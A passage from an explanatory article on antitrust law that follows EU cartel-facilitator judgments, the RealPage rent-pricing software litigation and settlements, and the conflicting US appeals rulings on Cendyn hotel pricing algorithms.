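AC-Treuhand also argued that it could not have foreseen this interpretation, because no EU court had ruled on a consultancy's role in a cartel when it did the work. The Court replied that the terms "agreement" and "concerted practice" were already broad, and that a professional firm should have taken legal advice if necessary. It added that the Commission had found a consultancy in breach of the same rule in a 1980 case about Italian glass. European Law Blog's *The Shortest Competition Judgment Ever* (2015) rejected this reasoning, pointing out that the Court had cited only judgments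 about members of cartels. The criticism is reasonable for AC-Treuhand's work in the 1990s, but a consultancy that helped a cartel today could hardly make the same argument.

The Court also approved how the Commission set the fines. The Commission normally starts from a firm's sales in the affected market, but AC-Treuhand had none. Its fees would have shown roughly what it earned but not the cartels' economic importance, so the Commission was free to choose a lump sum.

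Eturas fits the same pattern, and Lawrance and Linsner consider the two judgments consistent. They add that a platform operator could not claim to be unaware of anticompetitive terms it had introduced itself.

### VM Remonts: when a client answers for its adviser

*VM Remonts*, which the Court decided on 21 July 2016, concerned three competing food suppliers that had bid for contracts to supply kindergartens in Latvia. According to Mondaq's *EU cartel and horizontal developments over the summer*, they used the same legal advisers, who coordinated the prices in their bids. One supplier said it had not known what the advisers were doing. Eubelius' *An undertaking is not automatically liable for violations of competition law* (2016) explains that one supplier had prepared its offer independently before sending it to the advisers.

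Latvia's competition authority fined all three. A regional court then annulled the decision against one of them, Pārtikas kompānija. The American Bar Association's *Developments Third Party Liability EU Competition Law* (2016) notes that the court had not found that the company's senior managers had authorised the adviser's actions or known of them. Latvia's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether the company could be liable anyway.

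A firm is automatically liable when its employees break competition law. The Court held that this rule does not extend to an independent adviser who sells services for payment, because the adviser is a separate business. Sanchez-Graells, in *CJEU rejected AG Wathelet's proposal for vicarious liability for agent's behaviour*, quotes the test for such advisers. A client can be liable for a concerted practice because of an independent provider's acts only if one of these conditions is met:

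- the provider was in fact acting under the client's direction or control;
- the client was aware of the anticompetitive objectives that its competitors and the provider were pursuing, and intended to contribute to them by its own conduct;
- the client could reasonably have foreseen the anticompetitive acts of its competitors and the provider, and was prepared to accept the risk.

The Court also said that a client can be liable if it meant to pass confidential information to competitors through the adviser, or if it expressly or tacitly consented to the adviser sharing it. This does not apply if the adviser used the client's information to complete competitors' bids without telling the client.

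Advocate General Melchior Wathelet had proposed a stricter rule. He would have presumed the client liable unless it produced convincing evidence in its defence, covering whether the adviser had gone beyond its assigned tasks, what precautions the client had taken in choosing and supervising the adviser, and how the client had reacted on learning of the misconduct. The Court left the burden of proof with the authority.

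Sanchez-Graells welcomed this result but criticised the condition about foreseeable acts. The Court had taken the condition from a case in which a firm attended cartel meetings and could see what its partners were likely to do. A client that attends no meetings cannot see its adviser's other work in the same way. He concluded that courts could not apply the condition without speculating, so the only reasonable reading was that they could never apply it.

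This probably goes too far. Suppose a bidder knows that its adviser is also writing competitors' bids for the same contract, and gives the adviser its own price without asking how the adviser will keep it confidential. A court could find with little speculation that the bidder could have foreseen the misuse. But it would also have to find that the bidder was prepared to accept the risk, and a careless bidder may never have thought about it.

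## Pooled private data and aligned rents: the RealPage case

Landlords who used RealPage's software signed a licence, let RealPage collect data about their leases every day, and received recommended rents that drew on their competitors' data as well as their own. They had less need for messages like those the poster sellers sent each other about prices, or those the E-TURAS administrator sent travel agencies about discounts.

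RealPage is the largest American provider of commercial revenue-management software for ordinary apartment buildings. In late 2022 and early 2023, after ProPublica's report, renters sued RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The Justice Department and a group of states sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six large landlords to the suit in January 2025.

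In some cities a large share of landlords used the software. In Washington, D.C., landlords used it to price well over 30 percent of apartments in buildings with at least five units, and about 60 percent in buildings with 50 or more, according to the D.C. Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Secures $1.4 Million from Two DC Landlords*. If a renter there turned down one building's offer, the next building was fairly likely to use the same software.

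### From signed leases to a recommended rent

Landlords track leases, rent payments and repairs in property-management software. AIRM and YieldStar took data from these records, whether a landlord used RealPage's own OneSite or another company's product, such as Yardi's Voyager. In its 2026 filing on Willow Bridge, a Dallas company that manages over 240,000 apartments, the Justice Department described daily data on how many tenants had renewed their leases, on what terms and at what price. A competitor can look up advertised rents online, but it normally cannot see how many people have applied for an apartment, what discount the new tenant received, or how many leases the building expects to renew.

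RealPage used the pooled data to train three models for AIRM. The AI Demand model predicts how likely a prospective tenant is to apply for an apartment in a particular building. AI Supply I and AI Supply II both predict how likely a current tenant is to renew, the first before the landlord has approved a new rent and the second afterward. At runtime, the software used these predictions, along with other data, to estimate supply and demand for each floor plan, meaning a group of similar apartments in one building.

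The recommendation also depended on how many apartments the landlord aimed to have leased by a given date. A lower target can produce a higher recommendation, because a landlord with 20 apartments to fill may need a lower rent than one with 15. The software showed where a floor plan's rent stood within a range of rents at other buildings.

When a building had less than two years of its own records, or too few apartments of one type, RealPage could fill the gaps in these calculations with data from another building. Two competing new buildings could therefore have rents based on the same borrowed data.

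The software recommended a rent for each floor plan and produced prices for individual apartments. Willow Bridge's staff reviewed the floor-plan recommendations daily. RealPage's pricing advisors helped landlords choose settings and review prices. A landlord could reject a recommendation, but could also turn on auto-accept, which applied any recommended rent within preset limits. The states allege that RealPage pushed property managers to accept recommendations automatically, according to the Oregon Attorney General's *Rent-pricing case moves forward* (2026).

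### How the guardrails pushed rents up

AIRM and YieldStar also contained rules called guardrails, which could override the models' recommendations. The Justice Department alleged that these guardrails tended to push rents above competitive levels. For example, according to the complaint, the software would not recommend a rent below the range of competitors' rents but could recommend one above it. The government called these limits a hard floor and a soft ceiling.

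Suppose competitors' rents put the range for a floor plan at $1,800 to $2,200. In a weak month, the models calculate that $1,710 would bring in the most revenue, but the software recommends $1,800, the bottom of the range. In a strong month, they calculate $2,310, and the software recommends that amount. The $1,800 floor alone raises the average of the two recommendations from $2,010 to $2,055.

The floor could also slow a general fall in rents. A landlord with many empty apartments has the strongest reason to cut its rent, and its competitors may then have to follow. If neither its software nor theirs recommends a rent below the range, the range will tend to fall more slowly. Any of the landlords could still charge $1,710, but only by deciding to override the software.

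A "sold-out" guardrail raised the recommended rent once a floor plan reached its target occupancy. A "governor" guardrail limited how far a recommendation could move from the previous day's. Such a limit can be harmless, since tenants and landlords both dislike sudden jumps, but it favours landlords if it lets rents rise faster than they can fall.

### What the Justice Department had to prove

The Justice Department made two claims under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which requires an agreement, and one under Section 2, which does not.

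The data-sharing claim was that landlords had agreed to give RealPage confidential information for use in their competitors' pricing. The Department argued that this harms renters even if no two buildings charge the same rent. Renters compare offers from several buildings, and landlords who cannot see each other's private data are more likely to compete for them. A landlord who doesn't know how full the building across the road is may offer a free month to be safe. If the landlord's recommended rent already reflects that building's occupancy, the landlord can offer the free month only when it is needed.

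The Department also alleged that, together, RealPage and the landlords who used its software had enough market power in each local market to harm renters. Market power matters under the rule of reason, but not under the per se rule.

The Department argued that each landlord, by licensing AIRM or YieldStar and using it as RealPage had designed it, agreed with RealPage to align its pricing with its competitors'. The landlords allegedly shared a way of setting rents and of responding when the market changed, though the rents themselves could differ, since a new building with a pool can charge more than an old one without. As evidence that RealPage and the landlords understood this, the complaint quoted the phrase "a rising tide rises all ships", which they used to explain that the software would move rents in a similar manner to the top and bottom of the market.

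Both claims relied on contracts between RealPage and individual landlords. Unlike prosecutors in the poster cases, the government did not have to prove that competitors had promised each other anything. This made the agreement easier to prove, but because businesses routinely sign software licenses, the government also had to show that these contracts, taken together, harmed competition.

Section 2 makes it unlawful to monopolise a market or attempt to. The Department brought its Section 2 claim only against RealPage, and the claim concerned the market for pricing software rather than apartments. RealPage's licences had given it a huge store of landlords' private data. The Department argued that other software companies could not compete with it on merit unless they signed similar agreements with landlords. A company is usually free to win customers by having a better product, and a product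 with more data may well be better. The monopolisation claim therefore depended heavily on the data-sharing claim, because RealPage's advantage would look much more like ordinary success if it could lawfully use the data.

RealPage responded that landlords made their own decisions. When the company settled, its chief executive, Dirk Wakeham, said that it helped them make "informed, independent decisions" (The Real Deal, *RealPage settles antitrust lawsuit with DOJ*, 2025). This answers the claim about aligned pricing better than the claim about data. A landlord that rejects half of RealPage's recommendations is plainly making some decisions for itself, but its lease data still influence its competitors' recommendations, and their data still influence the recommendations it accepts.

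Some of the alleged coordination happened outside the software. The Justice Department says RealPage held user meetings where competing landlords discussed pricing strategies and market trends based on private data. If so, the landlords had the kind of direct contact that courts look for in a traditional conspiracy, although discussing strategy is not the same as agreeing on a rent.

### How much renters may have overpaid

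RealPage insists that its data historically pushed rents down. Pricing software can do this when it shows a landlord early that many tenants are about to leave. The landlord can then cut rents in time to fill the apartments, rather than keep rents too high and lose money on empty ones. However, a hard floor on rents like the one in the complaint would have blocked some of these cuts, so the claim needs evidence from weak markets as well as strong ones.

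The renters' side in the litigation estimates overcharges of 2 to 13 percent, depending on the local market, according to IBTimes UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025?*. On a monthly rent of $2,000, that would be $40 to $260. The payment plan in the renters' class settlement uses these estimates to divide the money, so a renter in a market at the top of the range receives six and a half times as much as one who paid the same rent in a market at the bottom. The landlords deny wrongdoing, and the estimates have not been tested at trial.

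Such estimates are difficult because they depend on the rent a landlord would have set without the shared data, which nobody can observe. Comparing buildings that used the software with buildings that did not can mislead, because companies that buy pricing software may also own newer buildings in faster-growing neighbourhoods, where rents would have risen more anyway. Comparing a building's rents before and after its owner adopted the software removes some of this problem, but rents may have changed for other reasons at the same time.

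Even a reliable estimate of how much rents rose would not show why they rose. The landlord might have become better at predicting demand, which is legal, or the software might have weakened competition. Better forecasting can benefit a landlord whatever software its competitors use, but coordination requires several landlords to take part. If rents rise more where a larger share of competing buildings use the same product, coordination becomes a more likely explanation, though those places may also differ in other ways.

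Comparisons with buildings that don't use the software can also understate the harm. In the earlier example of two sellers, a seller whose rival charges 55 instead of 40 does best by raising its own price from 40 to 43.75, without joining any agreement. Landlords outside RealPage's system could likewise raise their rents when competitors did, which would make the gap between the two groups of buildings smaller than the true overcharge.

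### What RealPage agreed to change

The settlement of 24 November 2025 gave RealPage 180 days to stop using other owners' private data when its software calculates a rent, with two exceptions. The software may still use the building owner's own private data and anything available to the public. The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) counts a rent as public if it appears on a website or in a brochure, or if the landlord would quote it to anyone who reasonably presents himself as a prospective renter. Giving information to RealPage does not make it public. The ban on showing landlords each other's data also covers data that are averaged, anonymized or old.

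The exceptions are narrow. RealPage may still borrow data for a building with less than two years of records, but only if the owner has no comparable building of its own. The data must come from a different metropolitan or commuting area, and RealPage may not use the same data for two owners' buildings in the same area. RealPage may also make limited use of market surveys from before 30 September 2024, in which it and landlords collected information by phone and e-mail, but it may not carry out new ones.

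RealPage may train its models on other owners' data only if the data is at least 12 months old and does not come from an active lease. For a model put into use on 1 January 2027, it could use data from a one-year lease that began in October 2025, which would have ended, but not from a two-year lease that began the same month, which would still be running. RealPage may also treat every lease in a copy of its database as inactive once the copy is 16 months old. This lets in a few leases that are still running, but only about 7 percent of American leases last longer than a year.

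The settlement also limits what the models can learn from the older data. RealPage may use rents to train only AI Supply II, which needs them to predict whether a tenant will accept a renewal offer. Its three existing models may distinguish between states but not between cities or neighbourhoods, and future models trained on other owners' private data may not distinguish between places within the country. The Department considered the state-level exception safe because states tend to be larger than the largest local rental market in the complaint.

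Several terms address the guardrails. In the example with the range from $1,800 to $2,200, a recommendation of $2,310 is 5 percent above the top. RealPage must now let the landlord choose settings that also allow recommendations 5 percent below the bottom, including the $1,710 that the old floor would have blocked. Limits on daily changes must be the same for increases and decreases, and the landlord must be able to set them. The sold-out guardrail may use only the building's own information, and RealPage may not lower the target number of leases except to round it to a whole number.

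Landlords must set their own limits for auto-accept. RealPage may not reward landlords for accepting recommendations, make recommendations harder to reject, or reward its own staff for persuading landlords to accept them. Its pricing advisors must attest, under penalty of perjury, that they have not passed on other owners' private data. User meetings may continue, but RealPage may not use them to discuss pricing strategies or market trends based on private data.

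A court-appointed monitor, selected by the Justice Department and paid by RealPage, will check compliance for three years. The Department can extend that term by up to 18 months. The government may also inspect the software's code and request documents explaining how RealPage trains it. These checks matter because a renter, or even a landlord, could not tell from a recommended rent whether it was calculated using a competitor's data. The judgment lasts seven years, but the government can end it after four.

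The settlement deals more thoroughly with shared data than with aligned pricing. It addresses the features that the Justice Department believed pushed rents up, but competing landlords can still use the same product, with the same models, and the software can still react to their public rents. If two buildings face similar conditions, it may still give them similar advice. According to *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns* (Perlman, 2026), the department told the court in May 2026 that the settlement fully resolved its concerns, despite criticism from a group that favours stronger enforcement. RealPage said that the settlement would "bless" its existing and future product changes.

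That goes further than the court did. The federal court in North Carolina approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*), and RealPage admitted no wrongdoing. A judge reviewing a government antitrust settlement asks only whether it is within the reaches of the public interest, and does not decide whether the defendant broke the law. RealPage can now point to rules that the Justice Department accepts, but the states and the renters did not have to accept them.

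### The landlords' settlements with the government

Cortland settled with the Justice Department in January 2025, on the day the government added it to the suit. Greystar followed in August 2025, LivCor (owned by the investment firm Blackstone) in December 2025, and Willow Bridge in July 2026. In September 2026, Monterose (2026) reported in *DOJ, Pinnacle Reach RealPage Rent-Fixing Settlement* that the Department had also settled with Pinnacle, a subsidiary of Cushman & Wakefield. Camden Property Trust had not settled with the Department at that point, according to Multifamily Dive.

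Greystar manages over 820,000 apartments, so the restrictions on it affect many renters. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of North Carolina's *Final Judgment* (2026), entered on 2 March, bars the company from using pricing software that uses other owners' private data at runtime or was trained on it. This is stricter than RealPage's own settlement, which allows training on old data. But the judgment exempts any product that meets the terms of RealPage's settlement, so Greystar can keep using RealPage's revised software.

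Greystar may not agree with a competing landlord, even tacitly, to use a particular pricing product. It also may not attend RealPage's user meetings. The judgment covers any software or outside service that generates rents or rent recommendations for apartment buildings, except general-purpose spreadsheets such as Excel. It does not exclude general-purpose AI systems, so it would probably cover a chatbot that Greystar used to recommend rents.

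Willow Bridge's settlement addresses a problem that could arise without RealPage. The company manages buildings for many owners, some of whom compete with each other, and it has its own pricing software, RaMI. If RaMI combined these owners' private data, Willow Bridge could align their rents, as RealPage allegedly did for landlords. The settlement therefore forbids Willow Bridge to pool rents, discounts or occupancy figures from buildings with different owners.

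Willow Bridge must accept a monitor if it uses another company's pricing software without adequate certification that the software follows the data rules. It must also make up to 15 employees available for interviews about the remaining defendants, and RealPage must do the same with at least 25. Each settlement has made it easier for the government to collect evidence against the companies that had not settled.

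Greystar and LivCor also settled with nine states for $7 million each. Courthouse News reported in March 2026 that Greystar's agreement with the states still needed the court's approval. The court approved LivCor's agreement in June, according to MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026).

### The renters' $360 million

The renters' lawsuits were combined in a federal court in Nashville, Tennessee. On 15 October 2026 the court gave final approval to settlements totaling $359,925,000 with 41 landlords and property managers, including Greystar, Equity Residential and Camden, which had still been fighting the Justice Department a month earlier. The settlements cover people who paid rent between 18 October 2018 and 21 November 2025 at a building licensed to use AIRM, YieldStar or LRO.

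Lawyers' fees take almost exactly a third of the settlement, about $120 million. After litigation expenses and payments to the renters who represented the class, about $222 million remains, and the cost of notifying renters and handling claims comes out of that. Renters must submit a claim by 29 January 2027. The settlement sets a minimum first payment of $10, and the rest depends on how much rent each person paid, the estimated overcharge in their market, and how many others submit claims.

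The total does not measure how much the landlords overcharged. Under American law, private plaintiffs who win an antitrust case can recover three times their losses plus their lawyers' fees, so a landlord who expects to win might still pay to avoid a trial. A renter with a strong case might also accept much less than the full amount to avoid the risk of losing. According to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the court has not decided who is right.

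### What remains undecided

As of early November 2026, no court had decided after a trial whether RealPage or any of the landlords broke antitrust law. The Justice Department's case against RealPage was over, but other plaintiffs still wanted a ruling.

The nine states still suing RealPage in North Carolina are California, Colorado, Connecticut, Illinois, Massachusetts, Minnesota, North Carolina, Oregon and Tennessee. RealPage argued that its settlement with the Justice Department made their claims moot, leaving nothing for a court to decide. Perlman (2026) reported on 1 October 2026, in *DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't End States' Antitrust Claims*, that the court refused to dismiss the claims. The states still have to prove their case.

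The renters' claims against RealPage, and against landlords who did not settle, also continued after the court approved the $360 million, though they may end soon. *Judge Rejects Updated AG Bid To Join RealPage Deal Talks* (Beck, 2026) reports that on 13 October the judge in Tennessee refused to let state attorneys general join negotiations over a possible further settlement, but said he would consider their objections to its terms.

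The attorneys general had reason to want a say, because earlier settlements had already ended part of some of their cases. In July 2026 the same court held that the District of Columbia, Kentucky, Maryland, New Jersey and Washington could seek fines and orders to change conduct, but not damages for residents whose claims the renters' settlements had resolved (Koenig, 2026, *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*). The District of Columbia has settled with some landlords separately. Avenue5 and Bell Partners agreed to pay $700,000 each, and two larger landlords agreed in September 2026 to pay a total of $9.3 million (Brown, 2026, *D.C. Landlords to Pay $9.3 Million to Settle Rent-Price Collusion Case*).

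New Jersey's suit has come closest to addressing who sets the rent. In a decision unsealed in May 2026, a federal judge there allowed antitrust claims to proceed against RealPage and most of the landlords. According to Koenig (2026), in *RealPage And Most Landlords Must Face NJ's Antitrust Claims*, the judge did so because the state had accused all but one landlord of largely ceding their individual pricing decisions to RealPage. If the case reaches trial, the landlords' records of accepted and rejected recommendations could be some of the most important evidence for both sides.

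## When using the same software counts as an agreement

The Justice Department built its case against RealPage on contracts between the company and individual landlords. A plaintiff who wants the per se rule needs an agreement among the competitors themselves, which is hard to prove when they license the same software and never contact each other. Two federal appeals courts have considered suits over hotels' use of pricing software from the same company, Cendyn. One upheld the dismissal of a suit by guests, and the other let a similar suit go ahead.

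Lawyers picture a hub-and-spoke conspiracy as a wheel. The hub is a business that deals with several competitors, usually as their agent, supplier or customer. The spokes are the competitors, each connected to the hub by its own contract or dealings. The rim is an agreement among the competitors, without which there are only separate contracts.

Competing sellers (the spokes) can form an agreement with each other (the rim) without meeting. In the earlier example of two sellers, a seller that raises its price from 40 to 55 alone loses 450 a week. Suppose a consultant tells each seller that the other has received the same advice, and both then charge 55. Each has taken a risk that makes sense only if it expected the other to follow. Courts used this kind of reasoning long before pricing software existed.

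### A letter to film distributors and a boycott of discount stores

In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the hub was a pair of affiliated cinema chains in Texas. In July 1934 their manager sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight as addressees. The chains would keep showing a distributor's best films at their usual prices only if the distributor restricted the cheaper cinemas that showed the films later. Those cinemas would have to charge at least 25 cents in the evening and could not show the films in double bills. The distributors imposed the restrictions in several cities.

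Prosecutors had no direct evidence that the distributors had discussed the letter with each other, but the Supreme Court inferred an agreement. Each distributor could see that its competitors had received the same demand. A distributor that complied alone risked losing business from the cheaper cinemas, while all of them could profit if they complied together. The new terms also departed radically from how they had done business. The Court added that it was enough that each distributor knew the letter invited joint action and then took part.

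In *Toys "R" Us v. FTC* (2000), the hub was a toy retailer worried about warehouse clubs such as Costco, which sold toys at very low prices. It persuaded leading toy makers to stop selling the clubs the same products it sold. The toy makers were reluctant to give up a growing group of customers, especially if their competitors kept supplying the clubs, so Toys "R" Us told them their competitors would join in. The Federal Trade Commission found an agreement among at least seven toy makers, and the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the finding.

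In both cases the competitors did something that would have been risky to do alone. Buying pricing software is different, because a hotel can profit from better forecasts even if no other hotel buys the same product. In *A Data Analytics Company as the Hub in a Hub-and-Spoke Cartel* (2026), the economist Joseph Harrington identifies another difficulty. A court may reasonably be suspicious when a toy retailer discusses its suppliers' dealings with other shops, but a pricing company's customers pay it to discuss prices with them.

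Harrington also explains why such a company would make an unusually effective hub. It receives its customers' prices continuously, so it can see immediately when one departs from a recommendation. It can threaten to withdraw the software from a customer that does not cooperate. And if its forecasts are valuable, customers have more to lose by leaving, so it can build a larger markup into its recommendations before they undercut the others.

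### Las Vegas: separate licences were not enough

In 2004, Caesars began using the software that later became Cendyn's, and by 2015 all the hotels in the Las Vegas suit were using it. Guests alleged that the hotels had agreed with one another to use the software and follow its recommendations, which would have been a rim. They also alleged that the hotels' separate licences, taken together, had raised room rates. A federal judge in Nevada dismissed both claims. The guests appealed but eventually abandoned the rim claim, so the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, considered only the licences.

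In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal. In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025), Judge Bea accepted that a software licence is an agreement, but not that this one restrained competition for hotel rooms. The licence required the hotel to pay Cendyn and Cendyn to supply software, and the hotel could still set its own rates and buy other companies' products. Bea wrote that, under the guests' theory, a hotel might have to defend its business practices in court because it had hired a painter for its dining room. Firms can also raise prices in a competitive market, so the rise in rates that the guests pointed to did not by itself show a restraint.

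Bea compared Cendyn to a market research firm. If several hotels learn from the same firm that their guests like to sleep late, they may all start charging for a later check-out, but each still wants to win guests from the others. This is a good answer to the argument that competitors are not allowed to share a supplier. It is less convincing as a description of Cendyn, because the research leaves each hotel to work out its own price, while Cendyn's software recommended a rate for each room at least once a day and could enter it in the hotel's system automatically.

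Bea limited the opinion's reach in its footnotes. He wrote that the analysis might change if Cendyn had shared each hotel's confidential information among its customers, which the guests had not alleged. He left open whether a firm restrains trade when it gives an outsider binding control over its prices. He also rejected the idea that hotels are protected from liability merely because they can refuse a recommendation. In 1960, the Ninth Circuit had upheld the conviction of a car dealers' association whose members agreed to use a price list as a starting point, even though each could charge something else.

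*American Antitrust Institute's AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion (2025)* explains why the institute, which favours stronger enforcement, asked a larger group of the court's judges to rehear the case. The institute said the software used the hotels' private data to make recommendations that raised prices. The guests had alleged that each hotel supplied private data, but according to Bea they had not alleged that one hotel's data affected another hotel's recommendations. On 20 April 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, which left the ruling in place but did not mean the justices agreed with it.

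### Atlantic City: the allegations that supported a rim

The guests in Atlantic City kept their claim that the hotels had agreed with one another, which would form the "rim" of the conspiracy. A federal judge in New Jersey dismissed it in September 2024, largely following the Nevada judge's reasoning. She noted that the hotels had started using the software at different times over 14 years, that they could set their own rates, and that the guests had not alleged that Cendyn pooled the hotels' data. The Third Circuit reversed her decision on 29 July 2026. The law firm Covington considers the reversal significant because the Ninth Circuit and several trial courts had previously rejected such claims (*Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Lawsuit*, 2026).

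The guests' most important allegation was that Cendyn's software continuously collected each hotel's current rates and occupancy, processed them along with its competitors' private data, and produced new rates several times a day. Each hotel allegedly knew that its recommendations were based partly on its competitors' data, and that the competitors knew this too. Cendyn had also allegedly told the hotels that if they all used the software, each would get significantly higher prices than it could alone. If the guests can prove that, Cendyn's pitch was close to the letter in *Interstate Circuit*, because Cendyn gave each hotel a reason to want the others to join.

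The guests also alleged that a Cendyn executive had urged casino hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom", and that Cendyn had led discussions with managers from the defendant hotels about avoiding price wars. The Third Circuit read this as telling hotels that they could avoid lowering their prices to compete. The context of the executive's remark will matter at trial. It comes from an industry publication in May 2020, when the pandemic had emptied hotels, and a consultant may advise against panic discounts without organising a cartel.

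The hotels often accepted Cendyn's recommended rates and faced obstacles to overriding them. The judges thought these facts supported an inference that the hotels had agreed to follow Cendyn's rates, which also helped the guests' case. Cendyn allegedly wanted hotels to override a rate only in cases of "need and extreme circumstances".

The remaining evidence was room rates. Between 2017 and 2019, average daily rates rose by about $15 at Bally's and $60 at Tropicana. In 2022 the hotels rented 5 percent fewer rooms than in 2019 but charged 25 percent more for them. Together these changes would have increased room revenue by about 19 percent. But in 2019 the industry earned about 55 percent of its revenue from casinos and about 19 percent from rooms, so it was harder to explain why these hotels would leave rooms empty than it would have been for an ordinary hotel.

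This evidence has weaknesses. Prices rose throughout the economy between 2019 and 2022, which explains part of the 25 percent increase. Hard Rock, which opened in 2018, also used the software, but its rates showed no clear trend and its occupancy mostly rose. The Third Circuit mentioned Hard Rock as an exception but did not consider whether its different results made an agreement less likely.

The judges did not consider the different adoption dates a serious problem because, in their view, the alleged conspiracy consisted of the hotels' continuous use of the software and the parallel movement of their rates, not the decision to buy it. Software can also gain new capabilities, or data from more competitors, after a hotel starts using it. The guests did not have to explain how the algorithm combined the hotels' data, since they could not inspect the algorithm before the pretrial exchange of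 evidence. *Mondaq's Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Atlantic City Hotel-Casinos (2026)* warns companies to be careful with such tools even if they believe the supplier keeps their data separate.

### Whether the two rulings conflict

Lawyers disagree about how much the Third Circuit's ruling differs from the Ninth Circuit's. Goerlich, Powell and colleagues' *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels (2026)* describes a potential conflict that could lead to Supreme Court review. *Baker McKenzie's United States Ninth Circuit on Algorithmic Pricing (2025)* had predicted such splits a year earlier, because the Ninth Circuit took a narrower view of shared algorithms than the Justice Department. But *Arnold & Porter's Leaving Las Vegas (2026)* calls the rulings "largely reconcilable" because the guests in the two cases made different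 claims and alleged different facts.

| | Las Vegas | Atlantic City |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement argued on appeal | Each hotel's licence with Cendyn | An agreement among the hotels through Cendyn |
| Competitors' private data | Not alleged to affect another hotel's rates | Allegedly used to calculate each hotel's rates |
| Recommendations accepted | 90 percent, according to Cendyn's marketing | 90 percent, according to Cendyn |
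| Overrides | Only staff with permission | Only staff with permission, and Cendyn scored the hotels |
| Result | Dismissal upheld | Suit allowed to proceed |

The first two rows explain most of the difference. Arnold & Porter also points to the hotels' acceptance of recommendations, but the Las Vegas guests had alleged the same 90 percent figure and a requirement to get permission for overrides. These facts did little to help them on appeal because they no longer claimed that the hotels had agreed to follow the rates.

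The Third Circuit conflicts more clearly with the Nevada trial judge. The New Jersey judge had found the two complaints substantially similar and relied on the Nevada decision when she dismissed the Atlantic City suit. The Third Circuit rejected that approach, but the Ninth Circuit never decided whether the Nevada judge had been right about the rim, the alleged agreement among the hotels themselves. Paul, Weiss' *Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Claims Against Casino Hotels* (2026) therefore calls the Atlantic City ruling the first appellate decision to squarely address what plaintiffs must allege in a hub-and-spoke case about algorithmic pricing.

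The two courts could still disagree in a future case. Judge Bea wrote for the Ninth Circuit that a hotel does not join an agreement merely by adopting software that it knows its competitors use. The Third Circuit found an agreement plausible partly because each hotel knew that its competitors' private data went into the shared calculation. A Las Vegas suit that alleged pooled data, and kept its claim that the hotels agreed with one another, would show whether the Ninth Circuit considers that knowledge enough.

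As of early November 2026, there were no reports that the Atlantic City hotels had asked the Third Circuit to rehear the case or the Supreme Court to review it. The ordinary deadline for a Supreme Court petition was 27 October, 90 days after the ruling, but an extension or a request for rehearing can postpone it.

### Spreadsheets and a guy named Bob

In its brief for the hotels, the International Center for Law & Economics argued that competitors who subscribe to the same software have not thereby agreed to anything. Thousands of hotels in different places used Cendyn's products. The group argued that if a hotel may lawfully adjust its rates by hand, it may also automate the work. It gave the example of petrol stations that use identical Excel formulas, then asked whether retailers would join a conspiracy by using the same pricing surveys, or manufacturers by using the same forecasting software.

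The two-seller example shows that identical formulas can be harmless. Each seller maximises its own profit by charging 30 plus a quarter of its rival's price. If both enter that formula in a spreadsheet and keep updating the rival's price, both prices settle at 40, the competitive price. A shared service that chooses one price to maximise their combined profit would recommend 55 to both. The outcome depends on whose profit the calculation maximises, and a court cannot infer that just from both sellers using the same product.

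The Third Circuit pointed to the pooled private data and to each hotel's alleged confidence that the others would not undercut it. The judges said the software was allegedly acting as a single decision-maker for most of the market. They compared it to a hypothetical Bob who collects competitors' secrets and then tells them all how to price.

The comparison with Bob is useful because it keeps a company from escaping the law simply by replacing a person with software. But Bob combines two activities, and a service could perform one without the other. Suppose Bob uses both sellers' private sales records to forecast demand, then tells each seller the price that is best for that seller alone. He might still recommend something close to 40, even though he has pooled their secrets. Bob's existence also does not prove a rim, because the sellers have no shared commitment if each thinks it has hired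 an ordinary consultant and does not know that Bob also advises its rival.

### What the Atlantic City guests still have to prove

The Third Circuit asked only whether the guests' allegations, if true, gave a reasonable expectation that evidence of an illegal agreement would emerge. It made no finding about how Cendyn's software works, and it noted that the guests would face a higher burden at the next stage. The hotels can ask for judgment in their favour before trial, and the guests will then need evidence that tends to exclude the possibility that the hotels acted independently. The guests must also persuade a judge to let them represent other guests as a class.

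To prove the hotels agreed, the guests will need evidence from inside the companies. The software's code and data records could show whether one hotel's private occupancy data affected another's rates. Contracts, sales presentations and e-mails could show whether the hotels knew of any such effect and expected one another to follow the recommendations. Records of overrides matter because the 90 percent figure came from Cendyn and might not describe these hotels if Cendyn calculated it from customers across the country.

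Even under the per se rule, the guests would have to show that the agreement made them pay more, because private plaintiffs can recover damages only for their own losses.

### *Duffy v. Yardi* and the argument about private data

Federal trial courts have applied different standards to shared software. In *Duffy v. Yardi Systems*, renters sued the property-software company Yardi and landlords that used its RENTmaximizer product. In 2024 a federal court in Seattle allowed a per se claim to proceed, as Arnold & Porter reports. In 2023 the federal court in Nashville had let renters' claims against RealPage proceed under the rule of reason. Neither decision binds other courts. In March 2026 a federal judge in Illinois dismissed *Segal v. Amadeus*, another suit about a common pricing algorithm.

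Under the per se rule, the renters could focus on whether the landlords had agreed on a method of setting rents, without proving harm in each rental market. The dispute over the standard is largely about whether shared software involves price-fixing between competitors or a set of contracts with a supplier.

The renters in *Duffy* argued that a landlord would not give its confidential information to software that sets its competitors' rents unless those competitors did the same. Harrington disagrees, because a landlord can benefit from a skilled pricing company's advice even if no competitor uses it, so handing over data may be in its own interest. He adds that competitors who receive only recommended prices could hardly work out one another's data from them. He therefore does not consider sharing data with a pricing company a plus factor.

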